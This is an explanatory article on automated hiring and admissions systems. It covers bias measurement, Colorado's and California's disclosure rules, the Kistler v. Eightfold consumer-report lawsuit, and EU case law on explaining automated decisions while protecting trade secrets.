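# Algorithmic transparency in hiring and admissions, and how a firm can show that its automated process is sound

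## What are automated hiring and admissions systems, and what would make one sound?

An automated selection system is software that scores, ranks, filters or recommends job applicants, employees or students. Employers use these systems mostly in the early rounds of recruitment, when one vacancy can draw thousands of applications. Universities use them to apply a formula to grades and to estimate which applicants they are likely to admit, and have very recently begun using them to mark essays. A person usually makes the final decision, but the software often determines which applications that person opens.

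Firms and universities use automated systems because they are fast and consistent. But a program with a mistake repeats it for every applicant it scores, sometimes at dozens of employers that bought the same product. Lawmakers and courts have begun to require firms and universities to disclose and justify these systems. A justification can mean several things, because people don't always mean the same quality when they call a system "sound."

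### One application, from data to decision

Outsiders rarely get to see a hiring system at work, but *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyses the records of pymetrics, a vendor of hiring tests. The records cover 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

An employer sends a job applicant to the pymetrics website to play 12 or 16 games. The games measure traits such as processing speed, planning ability and willingness to take risks. The software converts the applicant's play into a long list of numbers, which it uses to produce a score between 0 and 1.

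The score comes from a model that pymetrics trains on two sets of earlier players: at least 50 people who already do the job, and a random selection from its own database. A high score means that the applicant plays more like the current staff than like the random group. The employer influences the score mainly by choosing which staff to include.

A score above 0.5 becomes "recommend" and a score below it "do not recommend", though some clients prefer finer bands or red, yellow and green labels. The employer then decides whom to interview. An average position drew 2,404 applications, and the software gave "do not recommend" to 41.8 percent of them. Bommasani and colleagues count these as rejections. That is an assumption, since their records end with the recommendation, but a recruiter seems unlikely to review by hand the roughly one thousand applications per position marked "do not recommend".

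Some systems have no cut-off. For *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) worked with a highly selective American university that had trained models on its past admissions. The models estimated each new applicant's probability of admission, and the software converted the estimate into a decile from 1 to 10. Admissions officers saw the decile next to the rest of the file. A high decile could move an application up the reading order, but no decile admitted or eliminated an applicant by itself.

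### The main kinds of system

Résumé scoring is probably the type of automated system most applicants have encountered. The program extracts skills, jobs and qualifications from the résumé and compares them with the job description. Some products remove personal details first, as the commercial system in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) does. The resulting "match score" can mean different things. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, Zhao and Wei (2026) distinguish whether a person is qualified for a job from whether either side is willing to respond, and warn that using one number for all of this makes systems easy to oversell.

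Some software filters people for jobs they never applied for. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) is an audit of how Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, matches registered job seekers with vacancies. An analyst turns what the employer wants into keywords and filters, searches a commercial platform, TalentClue, and builds a shortlist by hand from the profiles it returns.

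Assessments produce new data about the applicant instead of relying on a résumé. They include personality tests, video interviews and games like those of pymetrics. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) lists commercial tools that analyse a candidate's words, facial expressions and voice.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can take the résumé and the job description as ordinary text and give a judgment in whatever form the employer requests. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested six forms on four models, using 210 résumés for 14 jobs. The forms included a pass/fail verdict, a numerical score, a choice between two candidates and a ranked list. Numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass/fail verdicts did, so two employers using the same model could get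 judgments of noticeably different quality, depending on the form they requested. Vendors have also begun to offer recruiting agents, which search for candidates and choose their own next steps. Zhao and Wei coded 40 representative works on recruitment software and found none showing that a program could safely make the final employment decision.

The most common and simplest tool in admissions is a formula applied to an applicant's record. Automated essay scoring is newer. Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025) describe a process in which one staff member and one AI model each score every essay on a 12-point scale. If the scores differ by more than two points, a second person reads the essay. Staff alone decide whom to admit. The university used to need two human readers for each essay, and it had received a record 57,622 first-year applications for the previous autumn.

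How common these systems are depends on what one counts. In December 2025, SHRM, the American association of human-resources professionals, surveyed more than 1,700 of them. Of these, 39 percent said their HR departments used AI, most often for recruiting (27 percent). Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60 percent used AI somewhere in HR. Bommasani and colleagues cite a figure of over 90 percent for American employers that screen or rank applicants with algorithms. The SHRM and Bommasani figures may well both be right, because a database that filters applicants by keyword runs an algorithm that few HR managers would call AI.

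Universities have been slower to adopt automated systems. Bloem, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and Practice in U.S. College Admissions*, found that 38 percent of colleges put at least some applicants through an institutional formula, while only 5 percent used AI to sort applications and 1 percent used it to score written material. Another 16 percent were considering AI scoring. The College Board approached about 2,800 institutions for the survey, and 345 responded. Their answers cover the 2024–25 cycle, before Virginia Tech introduced its AI reader. By January 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* described admissions departments across the country as turning to AI for essays and transcripts. The share using AI has probably risen since the survey, but it is unclear by how much.

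### Who is responsible, and what counts as discrimination

The developer, or vendor, is the firm that builds or sells a system, and the deployer is the employer or university that uses it. Pymetrics was a developer and its 156 clients were deployers. Some organisations are both, such as Virginia Tech, whose own researchers built its essay reader.

A protected characteristic is a trait whose use in decisions is restricted by law, such as race, sex, age or disability. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of such a trait. For example, TalentClue's search filters include age and gender. An analyst who set the gender filter to men only, for a job that either sex could do, would be treating women differently because of their sex.

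Disparate impact can arise without any such intention, when a neutral practice excludes one protected group at a markedly higher rate than another. The basic measure is the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants who pass a given step. American regulators divide the lower rate by the higher and treat a ratio below four-fifths as a warning sign. Across all jobs, pymetrics recommended 58.3 percent of the white applicants and 52.5 percent of the Black applicants who had stated their race, a ratio of about 0.90. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, about one in ten of those they could test had a ratio below four-fifths for Black applicants, and the disparity was too large to attribute to chance. This happened even though pymetrics had tried to remove bias from every model and the games contained no overt information about race.

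### Three senses of "sound"

A system is regular if it follows its stated rule, valid if it measures what it claims to measure, and lawful if its use complies with the law. A system can have any two of these qualities without the third.

Suppose an employer uses software to rank would-be accountants by their reaction time in a game. The software ranks them exactly as specified, and pass rates are similar for men and women and for young and old. The system is regular and, in the United States, quite possibly lawful, because employers there generally have to justify a test under discrimination law only once it has produced a disparity. But the ranking is still worthless if reaction time has nothing to do with accounting, and this fault can go unnoticed for years. The pymetrics records are detailed enough to recompute scores and compare groups. However, Bommasani and colleagues did not measure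 whether performance in the games predicts performance at work, and they cite critics who doubt that it does.

A score can also be unlawful even if it predicts well. Suppose that people with gaps in their employment history do leave new jobs sooner, and that a program marks them down for it, as instructed. Because some of those gaps come from illness, the program would exclude disabled applicants at a higher rate. Its accuracy would not necessarily make it lawful, particularly if the employer could have used another measure that predicted just as well and excluded fewer of them. HR Dive (2026) reports that plaintiffs suing Workday, a large supplier of HR software, allege that its tools considered employment gaps and medical leave. No court has yet found that they did so unlawfully.

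Language models have made regularity harder to achieve, even though computers are good at following rules. An employer might adopt a good rule, that the better qualified of two candidates goes through, and choose criteria that are both predictive and lawful. But Roy and colleagues found that when a model compared two résumés, the order in which they appeared significantly changed which one it picked, so a candidate could lose under that rule because their résumé came second in the prompt.

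The university that Lee and colleagues studied is a less clear-cut case. They trained two models on the same kinds of data from slightly different past years. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they put more than 70 percent of applicants in different deciles. Each model applied its own rule consistently. However, the university's practice was to show officers an applicant's predicted chance of admission, and most applicants had two equally defensible predictions. The officers were barely swayed by which one they saw. An institution can restore consistency by using one version for everybody, but the choice of version is just as arbitrary.

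### What a firm may have to disclose

Requests for "transparency" mix up three things: the fact that a firm uses a system, how the system reached a particular result, and evidence that the system works. For pymetrics, explaining a result would mean giving the score, the cut-off and the features of play that affected the score. Evidence that the system works includes whether its scores relate to performance, what the selection rates are, and how often its results change for no good reason.

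Telling applicants that software is used, explaining individual decisions, and checking for bias across many cases are separate tasks, and doing one accomplishes very little of the others. Giella (2026) reports in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that Connecticut has required companies since October 2026 to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring. Colorado and California have written rules of their own. An applicant who receives only a notice still does not know why the software turned them down. Even a full explanation of one rejection cannot reveal that the program passes over older applicants in general, because that pattern only appears across many cases. Explanations from language models can also be unreliable, since Roy and colleagues found that the models' stated reasons often did not match their decisions.

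Evidence that a system works is the hardest of the three to provide, and many firms have none of their own. In the SHRM survey, 56 percent of respondents said that their organisation did not formally measure the success of its AI investments. Vendors' evidence may also prove less than it seems to. Zhao and Wei caution that a model's better performance on a company's historical data does not prove that it improves hiring.

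Applicants ask because they want to know what happened to them and whether they can contest it. Regulators care more about patterns, and ask for audits and records. Courts ask once somebody sues, and they can compel a firm to hand over what it would never publish. In the prominent Workday case, a federal court in San Francisco let an age discrimination claim proceed in May 2025 on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reported. That was a preliminary step with a low bar, not a finding that Workday had discriminated. According to the law firm Proskauer, Workday told the court that 1.1 billion applications had been rejected using its software tools in the period at issue.

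An individual applicant has almost no way to investigate any of this. Rejected applicants see only their own outcome and cannot tell who else applied or whether a program or a recruiter produced it. Rejections from two companies may even come from the same model, since 42 of the pymetrics models served more than one employer.

Asking the employer may not help either. TalentClue withheld its matching logic from Barcelona Activa, its own customer, and from Galdón-Clavell's audit team. The agency kept no record of which keywords the analysts chose or why they left a candidate off a shortlist, and nobody recorded which profiles the search had excluded. If a job seeker had asked why they never came up in a search, the agency's staff could not have found out.

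Researchers can see somewhat more, but usually on the vendor's terms. Bommasani and colleagues got their data through an agreement with pymetrics that barred the company from vetoing or editing the research and required them to keep proprietary information confidential. The data were still incomplete. About 60 percent of the applicants had not stated their race, and the researchers could test a position for disparities only if at least 30 of its applicants had stated theirs.

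## What must an applicant be told when software helps decide?

From 1 January 2027, an employer that uses software to help turn down a job applicant in Colorado will have to explain to the applicant in writing, within 30 days, how the software contributed to the decision. Businesses in California must comply with that state's own rules from the same day. Until now, American applicants have had a comparable right mainly when a background check counted against them. The plaintiffs in one lawsuit want that right to also cover software scores.

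### Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189

Colorado first legislated in 2024, but that act never took effect. It would have imposed duties on firms that included reasonable care, risk-management programmes and impact assessments, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). Legislators introduced its replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 1 May 2026 and passed it by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, and the governor signed it on 14 May (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). The new act drops all three duties and focuses on telling people about the software.

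An employer can now comply with the act without checking whether its software recommends men more often than women, and the act doesn't require anyone else to check in advance. Discrimination law still applies, and complying with the act is no defence to a discrimination claim.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT), which is software that processes personal data and produces a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output that somebody uses in a decision about a person. The duties apply when the output "materially influences" a decision about employment, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care or public services. This means roughly that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the result. The act excludes spreadsheets that a person analyses by hand and tools that only summarise or organise information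 for a human reader.

Before using a covered system, a deployer must give people a clear notice that it uses one, with instructions for finding out more. A prominent notice near the online application form is enough.

The deployer must give the fuller disclosure only after an adverse outcome, meaning a decision that denies, ends or materially reduces an opportunity, or offers it on materially worse terms. Within 30 days, the deployer must describe the decision and the software's role in it in plain language, and explain the person's rights. It must also offer a simple way to request the system's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data it used.

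### What the letter has to say

The legislature left the details to the Attorney General, Phil Weiser. His Department of Law published draft rules on 11 August 2026 and a revised draft on 6 October. Staney (2026) reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, that Weiser adopted the rules on 19 November, though they were not yet final in early December.

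The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, best shows the kind of letter the department had in mind. The department changed parts of this first draft before adoption. For example, the draft gave employers ten business days to answer an emailed request for details, while Staney reports that the adopted rules give them 15 days.

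Under the draft, an employer would have to state the specific purpose of the software and the role of any people involved. In the department's example, an employer tells a rejected candidate that the software produced a score and that this score counted equally with the interviewers' scores. The employer would also have to give the principal reasons for the rejection. "Credit score and length of employment" would be specific enough, but "internal standards or policies" would be too vague.

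If a score was a principal reason, the letter would have to include the score and identify the data behind it. If the software inferred something about the applicant, the letter would have to name the inference. In the department's example, an employer has to tell an applicant that it rejected them because its system inferred their socioeconomic status from their job history and where they live. An employer that rejects people automatically for one fact, such as a recent felony conviction, would have to disclose that fact. If the application was incomplete, the letter would have to list what was missing.

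The draft treats an employer as out of compliance if it cannot accurately explain the principal reasons for the outcome. An employer using a language model would find this hard, since Roy and colleagues found that the reasons such models generate often do not match their decisions. If the employer pasted the model's explanation into the letter, it might be giving the applicant false reasons.

An accurate letter may also be evidence against the employer that sends it. The department gives "the applicant's health condition information" as an example of a sufficiently specific reason, but warns that its examples do not imply that using such information is legal. An applicant who received a letter giving that reason would have good reason to consult a lawyer. The act leaves existing discrimination claims intact, so the disclosure could help the applicant more as a starting point for such a claim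 than through anything the act itself provides.

### What an applicant can correct

After an adverse outcome, an applicant can ask how to obtain the personal data that the employer used and how to correct factual errors in it. They can also ask for a person to review and reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The right to correct does not cover opinions, predictions, scores or protected evaluations.

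The line between data and scores makes some sense. A date of employment is either right or wrong, while a score of 43 is a judgement, and an employer could hardly run a recruitment process if applicants could edit their own scores. But applicants are more likely to object to the score than to the data. Someone who thinks the software undervalued ten years of relevant experience has no factual error to point to and must rely on the human review.

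The act also protects trade secrets. A deployer can withhold one from the applicant, and a developer can withhold one from the deployer, as long as they tell the other party that they are withholding something. The deployer must name the system and its data sources only to the extent that the developer has passed on that information. TalentClue kept its matching logic from its customer, Barcelona Activa, and a Colorado employer in that position would have trouble writing an accurate rejection letter.

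### One rejection, step by step

Suppose a woman applies for a job at a warehouse company in Denver. The careers page has a notice that the company uses software to score applications. The software misreads her résumé and records eight months of experience instead of eight years. A recruiter sees her score of 43, and the company rejects her on 1 March 2027. This example uses the deadlines that Staney reports from the adopted rules and assumes that the time for human review starts when she requests it.

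| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The company rejects her |
| 31 March | Last day for the company to send the disclosure (30 days) |
| 5 April | She asks for more information about the system and its data |
| 20 April | Last day for the company to answer (15 days); she spots the mistake and asks for a human review |
| 30 April | Last day for the company to confirm her request (10 days) |
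| 4 June | Last day for the company to finish the review (45 days) |

If the company uses all the time it has, she gets her answer 95 days after the rejection. If she had asked for the review on the day the disclosure arrived, the wait would have been 75 days. She can have the eight months corrected to eight years because it is a factual error, but she cannot demand a correction of the 43. Whether the company reconsiders her depends on the review.

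By June, the company will probably have hired somebody else, and the act does not require it to keep the vacancy open. The law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026) mentions a provision in the August draft to suspend the adverse outcome, where possible, while the employer corrects wrong data. It is hard to see how that would work for a single job that somebody else has already started. The process suits decisions that an employer can reverse, such as denying a promotion or leaving someone out of a pool of candidates for future openings. For most rejected applicants, the main benefit may be that the company stops using the wrong data the next time they apply.

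### California's version

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the Colorado act with California's new regulations, which implement part of the state's consumer privacy law. That law covers only businesses that meet at least one of three thresholds: about $28 million in annual revenue, the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing personal information. The Colorado act has no such thresholds and also applies to nonprofits.

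The two states put the main explanation at different points. In California most of it comes first, in a notice that the business must give no later than when it collects the information it plans to process. The notice must cover:

- which categories of personal information affect the output
- what kind of output the system produces and how the business uses it
- whether the output is the sole factor, and what role people play
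- how to opt out, and how the business decides about people who do
- how to ask for access, and that the business will not retaliate

An applicant who then uses the right of access can learn how the system processed their information, including its parameters, the output it produced about them, and how the business used that output. The text of Colorado's act does not go this far, although Colorado's August draft would also have given applicants their scores. California's regulations do not mention correction, but the state's privacy law has a separate right to correct personal information, which may fill the gap.

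Colorado has no opt-out. In California, a business must either let people opt out in favour of another process or let them appeal afterwards to a person with authority to overturn the decision. It need offer neither for a tool it uses solely to assess ability to perform in hiring or admissions, if the tool works and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer that relied on this exception could have to explain its software to applicants but could still require them to be assessed by it.

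### One résumé-ranking tool in two states

California's definition of ADMT is also much narrower than Colorado's. The software must replace or substantially replace human decision-making, meaning the business uses the output without human involvement. For involvement to count, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. Colorado's act applies to software that only guides or assists a decision, if its influence is material.

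Suppose a large retailer advertises one job in Denver and one in Sacramento and gets 40 applications for each. The same program ranks both sets of résumés. In each city, a trained recruiter reads all 40 alongside the ranking and picks five people to interview. The recruiters are free to ignore the ranking and sometimes do.

In Sacramento this probably does not count as ADMT, because the recruiter meets all three conditions. The 35 people who miss out would then have no right to a notice, to access or to an opt-out under these regulations. In Denver, Staney reports, the adopted rules presume that the software materially influenced the decision whenever it ranks or scores people and the employer looks at the result before or while deciding. The retailer would owe 35 disclosures unless it could show that the recruiter had made an independent assessment, which it might be able to do if she had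 kept notes on each résumé.

Suppose the Sacramento job attracts 2,400 applications, about the average for a position in the pymetrics records, and the recruiter reads only the top 50, so nobody analyses anything about the other 2,350 applicants. The program would probably be ADMT in California for those applicants, even though the software is the same and the recruiter is just as conscientious. The law firm Littler uses a similar example, in which software ranks thousands of online applicants for a few positions, to show where the required human involvement may not be practical.

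A California employer can exempt a tool from the rules by having staff read more applications. A Colorado employer can do something similar but must keep the evidence. While Colorado's rules were still in draft, the law firm Fisher Phillips (2026) advised employers to expect them to cover any tool that ranks or scores people.

### Illinois and Connecticut

Illinois has required notice since 1 January 2026 under House Bill 3773. According to JD Supra's *Illinois Adopts AI-in-Employment Regulations*, the duty arises whenever an employer uses AI to "influence or facilitate" a covered employment decision, which is closer to Colorado's threshold than California's. The National Law Review lists what the state's draft rules would put in the notice: the product and its developer, the decisions it influences, its purpose and the data it processes, the types of job, a contact person, and how to ask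 for an accommodation, such as an adjustment for a disability. Applicants would get much more information before applying than in Colorado, but nothing on the list would tell rejected applicants about their own results.

Connecticut's 2026 CART Act imposed its first duties on 1 October. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) describes a requirement about layoffs in addition to the duty to tell applicants about AI in hiring. When Connecticut employers file the advance notice of large layoffs required by the federal WARN Act, they must now disclose whether the layoffs involved AI.

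### Is an applicant's score a consumer report?

*Kistler v. Eightfold*, a lawsuit filed in January 2026, could matter more to applicants than any of these state laws. Eightfold sells software that scores job applicants for employers. The plaintiffs argue that such a score is a "consumer report" under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the 1970 federal law that governs credit files and background checks.

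That law gives applicants several rights that Colorado's act does not. An employer must tell an applicant in writing that it intends to obtain a report, and get their permission. Before it rejects them because of the report, it must give them a copy and a summary of their rights. The applicant can then dispute inaccurate information with the agency that produced the report, which normally has 30 days to investigate. If the agency or employer breaks the law, the applicant can sue. A wilful violation can cost between $100 and $1,000 per person even if the applicant cannot prove a loss, so a vendor that scores millions of people could owe a very large sum.

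The biggest difference is timing. The Denver applicant learned about her eight missing years up to seven weeks after the company rejected her. Under the older law, an employer has to show the applicant the report before it decides, while a correction can still change the outcome.

Whether a vendor is a consumer reporting agency depends on what it does. The act defines such an agency as a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people, for a fee, in order to supply reports on them to others. Plaintiffs can argue that this covers a vendor that evaluates an applicant and sends the result to an employer. Such a vendor seems to fit the definition fairly well, and the definition has no exception for evaluation by software. The vendor can reply that it only supplies a tool, which the employer uses to evaluate résumés that applicants sent to the employer. By that logic, a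 spreadsheet company does not become a credit bureau when a bank uses its program to calculate credit scores.

I expect the source of the data to matter a lot. If the software sees only the application, the comparison with the spreadsheet is fairly convincing. If the vendor adds information from elsewhere, or compares the applicant with profiles it collected itself, it looks much more like a background-check company. Even if the plaintiffs are correct, the right to dispute might help applicants less than it seems to. It covers inaccurate or incomplete information, and it is difficult to prove that a prediction of mediocre performance is inaccurate before the applicant has done the job.

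An example in the August draft from Colorado's regulator shows how federal and state rights would fit together. An employer's software uses a consumer report to choose 10 of 87 applicants for interviews, and the employer sends the other 77 the notice that federal law requires. The employer does not have to send a separate Colorado disclosure if that notice also explains how to get details of the system and exercise the state rights.

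### Objections from business and from advocates

Business groups complained most about the short time to comply. The timetable on the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page left public comment open until 26 October, and adoption on 19 November gave firms six weeks before the rules were to take effect. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other groups raised concerns at the October hearing about the deadline and possible conflicts with existing laws.

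*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) presents the position of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a national business federation. The Chamber wanted businesses to have at least twelve months to comply after the final rules were published or, failing that, a grace period or staged dates. It also complained that the department had published no estimate of the rules' cost.

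The department kept the date of 1 January 2027 and replied that the Attorney General would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms came into compliance. Crenshaw objects that this reply binds nobody and that the department did not define those words. The first objection is fair, because a later Attorney General could take a stricter view. The department had less freedom to change the date than the Chamber's request suggests, because the legislature set it in the act and required the Attorney General to adopt rules by then. Delaying the rules would have left firms with the same duties and less guidance.

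The technology trade association CCIA (2026) argued that Colorado's test for coverage, any factor that is more than trivial, is far lower than California's, and that the difference would force firms to run separate compliance systems for each state. The résumé-ranking example shows that the difference is real. But California's threshold leaves 35 rejected applicants in Sacramento with no information about software that may well have influenced the recruiter. The Colorado rules kept the presumption and gave employers a way to rebut it.

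Advocates wanted stronger rules. The privacy group EPIC filed joint comments with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, and one of EPIC's lawyers testified at the hearing. The act itself gives good reason to worry about vague explanations and weak enforcement. It requires a "plain language description" of the software's role but does not mention the reasons for a rejection. The August draft of the rules largely addressed this omission by requiring specific reasons, but rules are easier to weaken later than a statute.

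The regulator cannot fix the act's enforcement problems through rules. Only the Attorney General can enforce the act's duties, and applicants get no new right to sue. Until 2030, before he acts on a violation he thinks can be cured, he must give the firm notice and 60 days to fix it, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the work in the 2026–27 fiscal year, assuming it would need another 0.4 of a full-time employee. The act will be in force for only half of that year, but it covers every employer, landlord and lender in the state that uses such software. Applicants who get no letter will usually not know they should have had one, so the department cannot expect many complaints to alert it to violations.

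### xAI's lawsuit

For now, the Attorney General may not be able to enforce the act. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the 2024 law, and the US Justice Department filed its own complaint. The compliance firm KPA reports that a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April, four days before legislators introduced the replacement.

Accounts differ on whether that order still applies. KPA thinks the new act has overtaken the litigation in practice, because it replaced the law that xAI had challenged. Mills said in October that enforcement was still suspended, and Staney wrote on 3 December that the hold lasts until two weeks after the judge rules. These later accounts are probably more reliable, though neither is a court document. If they are correct, Colorado employers will have duties from 1 January that nobody can enforce, because a court order bars the only person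 with the power to enforce them from doing so.

An employer would be unwise to treat the hold as an extension. The act applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, and two weeks is much too short to build a disclosure process from nothing. Unless the judge or the Attorney General decides otherwise, rejections made during the hold could still count as violations once it ends.

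## Can a firm keep its model secret and still explain a decision?

In Colorado, a firm can withhold a trade secret from a rejected applicant as long as it tells the applicant that it is withholding something. In the European Union, a firm that wants to keep part of an explanation secret has to show that part to a regulator or a judge, who decides how much the applicant gets to see. A European firm can therefore usually explain a decision without revealing its formula.

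### What the GDPR requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A firm that relies on contract or consent must still let the person argue their side, contest the decision and have a human step in.

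Article 15 lets people ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them. If the organisation makes automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years over whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual result. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled most of the argument in two cases about credit scores.

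### When a score is itself the decision

A bank refused a German woman a loan after it received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets, and added that its customers made the actual decisions.

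In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score, if a lender "draws strongly" on that score. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU reasoned that otherwise nobody would have to explain the score properly, because the duty to explain would fall on the bank while only the agency had the necessary information.

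The same reasoning could apply to hiring. If a European employer rejected nearly everyone the pymetrics software marked "do not recommend", a court would probably treat that label as the decision. The deciles that Lee and colleagues studied would probably not count as decisions, because they barely influenced the admissions officers.

It is less clear whether applicants could demand the explanation from the vendor. The law firm Bristows noted in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the ruling extended Article 22 to service providers that generate scores. But SCHUFA ran its scoring business on its own account, which made it a "controller", the GDPR's term for an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A hiring vendor can say that it only follows the employer's instructions. If so, the employer owes the explanation and should have a contract that obliges the vendor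 to supply the details. Barcelona Activa could not get TalentClue's matching logic, so it would have had little to tell applicants.

### What the explanation must contain

The second case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer in Austria a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet then sent her information that suggested her credit was very good, and said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explained too little. The firm sent nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the firm had done enough.

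A court-appointed expert thought the firm should disclose the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value the formula gave the customer on each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let the customer check this information, the expert also wanted a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and the result. Even if its system is complicated, the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used. Sending the person a complex formula or a detailed account of every step does not count as an explanation. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed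 the result.

The judges also struck down Austria's rule that a trade secret generally defeats a request for access. A firm that claims secrecy must give the protected information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests case by case. *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring* (Antunes, 2025) concludes that laws and practices that let trade secrets automatically block access need revising.

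Under this arrangement, the applicant gets an account she can understand, and an official can check whether it is true. That requires officials with the time and skill to check. The process can also be slow. The customer in Vienna was still waiting more than five years after she won, which is too long for an applicant who wants the job.

### Two public employers that lost

Courts have been tougher on secrecy when a government uses the software on its own staff. The Houston school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a program from the company SAS that estimated how much each teacher had contributed to pupils' test results. The district used low scores as grounds for dismissal. SAS kept its source code and many of its methods secret, the district did not check the scores, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce them.

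In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the teachers' constitutional due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to find out whether their scores were correct. A typing mistake or a bug could have caused an error that no teacher could have found. The judge did not order SAS to reveal anything. He reasoned that if a secret algorithm was incompatible with due process, the remedy was to stop the district's policy and leave the trade secret alone. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

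The teachers won on whether they could check that the system was regular, but lost their challenge to its validity. They had argued that the scores were too unreliable to use at all, but the Constitution only requires a public policy to be rational, which is a low bar. The precedent does not cover private employers, because due process binds only the government. It protected these teachers because they had a legal interest in keeping their jobs, which an applicant does not usually have.

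After a 2015 reform, Italy's education ministry used an algorithm to assign teachers to schools. Some teachers were sent to distant provinces while lower-ranked colleagues got the posts they had wanted. In April 2019, the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled (judgment 2270) that the algorithm was an administrative rule like any other, even though it was written as mathematics. The ministry therefore had to disclose who designed it, how it reached decisions, what it prioritized and what data it used, and to translate the formula into the legal rule behind it. The judges held that the procedure was invalid on the ground alone that it was impossible to understand how the posts had been allocated.

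That December the court ruled on the suppliers' claim to confidentiality (judgment 8472 and others). It held that a firm that supplies a tool for exercising public power accepts the transparency that comes with that power. This went further than the European court did about five years later, and it seems right for a public body. If an official applied the rule by hand, anyone could read it, and the ministry should not be able to make it secret by buying software.

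### New rights, and some that may shrink

Article 22 generally does not apply if a person makes the decision with real input of their own. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of these cases. It applies to decisions that a deployer bases on output from a "high-risk" system, a category that includes software for recruitment and university admissions. Someone significantly affected by such a decision who thinks it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The recruiter in Sacramento who reads all 40 résumés alongside a ranking would have to give such explanations on request if she worked in Berlin.

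The start date of this right is uncertain. It was originally 2 August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed the rules for high-risk systems in employment and education to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reports. The law firm Cuatrecasas writes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the act's chapter III. Article 86 is in chapter IX, so an applicant could argue that it already applies. An employer could answer that the provision classifying systems as high-risk is in the postponed part, so no hiring system is legally high-risk yet. The employer's reading better fits the purpose of the delay, though the text supports the applicant's reading at least as well.

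The EU is negotiating changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a European Trade Union Institute study that applied the European Commission's proposal to past workplace cases. In one, Uber drivers had used access requests to learn how the company's systems matched, priced and rated them. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to disclose specified data and meaningful information about some of its systems. The Commission's proposal would give companies more grounds to refuse such requests, for example if the worker was collecting evidence for an employment dispute. It would also make automated decisions easier to defend as necessary for a contract, even if a human could have made them.

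The member states have resisted parts of this. The digital rights network EDRi, in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), found that an early compromise text had apparently dropped the changes to Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a June draft, would let a firm refuse an access request if it could show that the person had an abusive intention, such as "the intention to adversely affect a judicial procedure". An employer facing a discrimination claim may well try to stretch that phrase to cover ordinary evidence-gathering. The Council agreed its final position in October, and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Parliament should settle its own in February. The current rights remain until the two agree.

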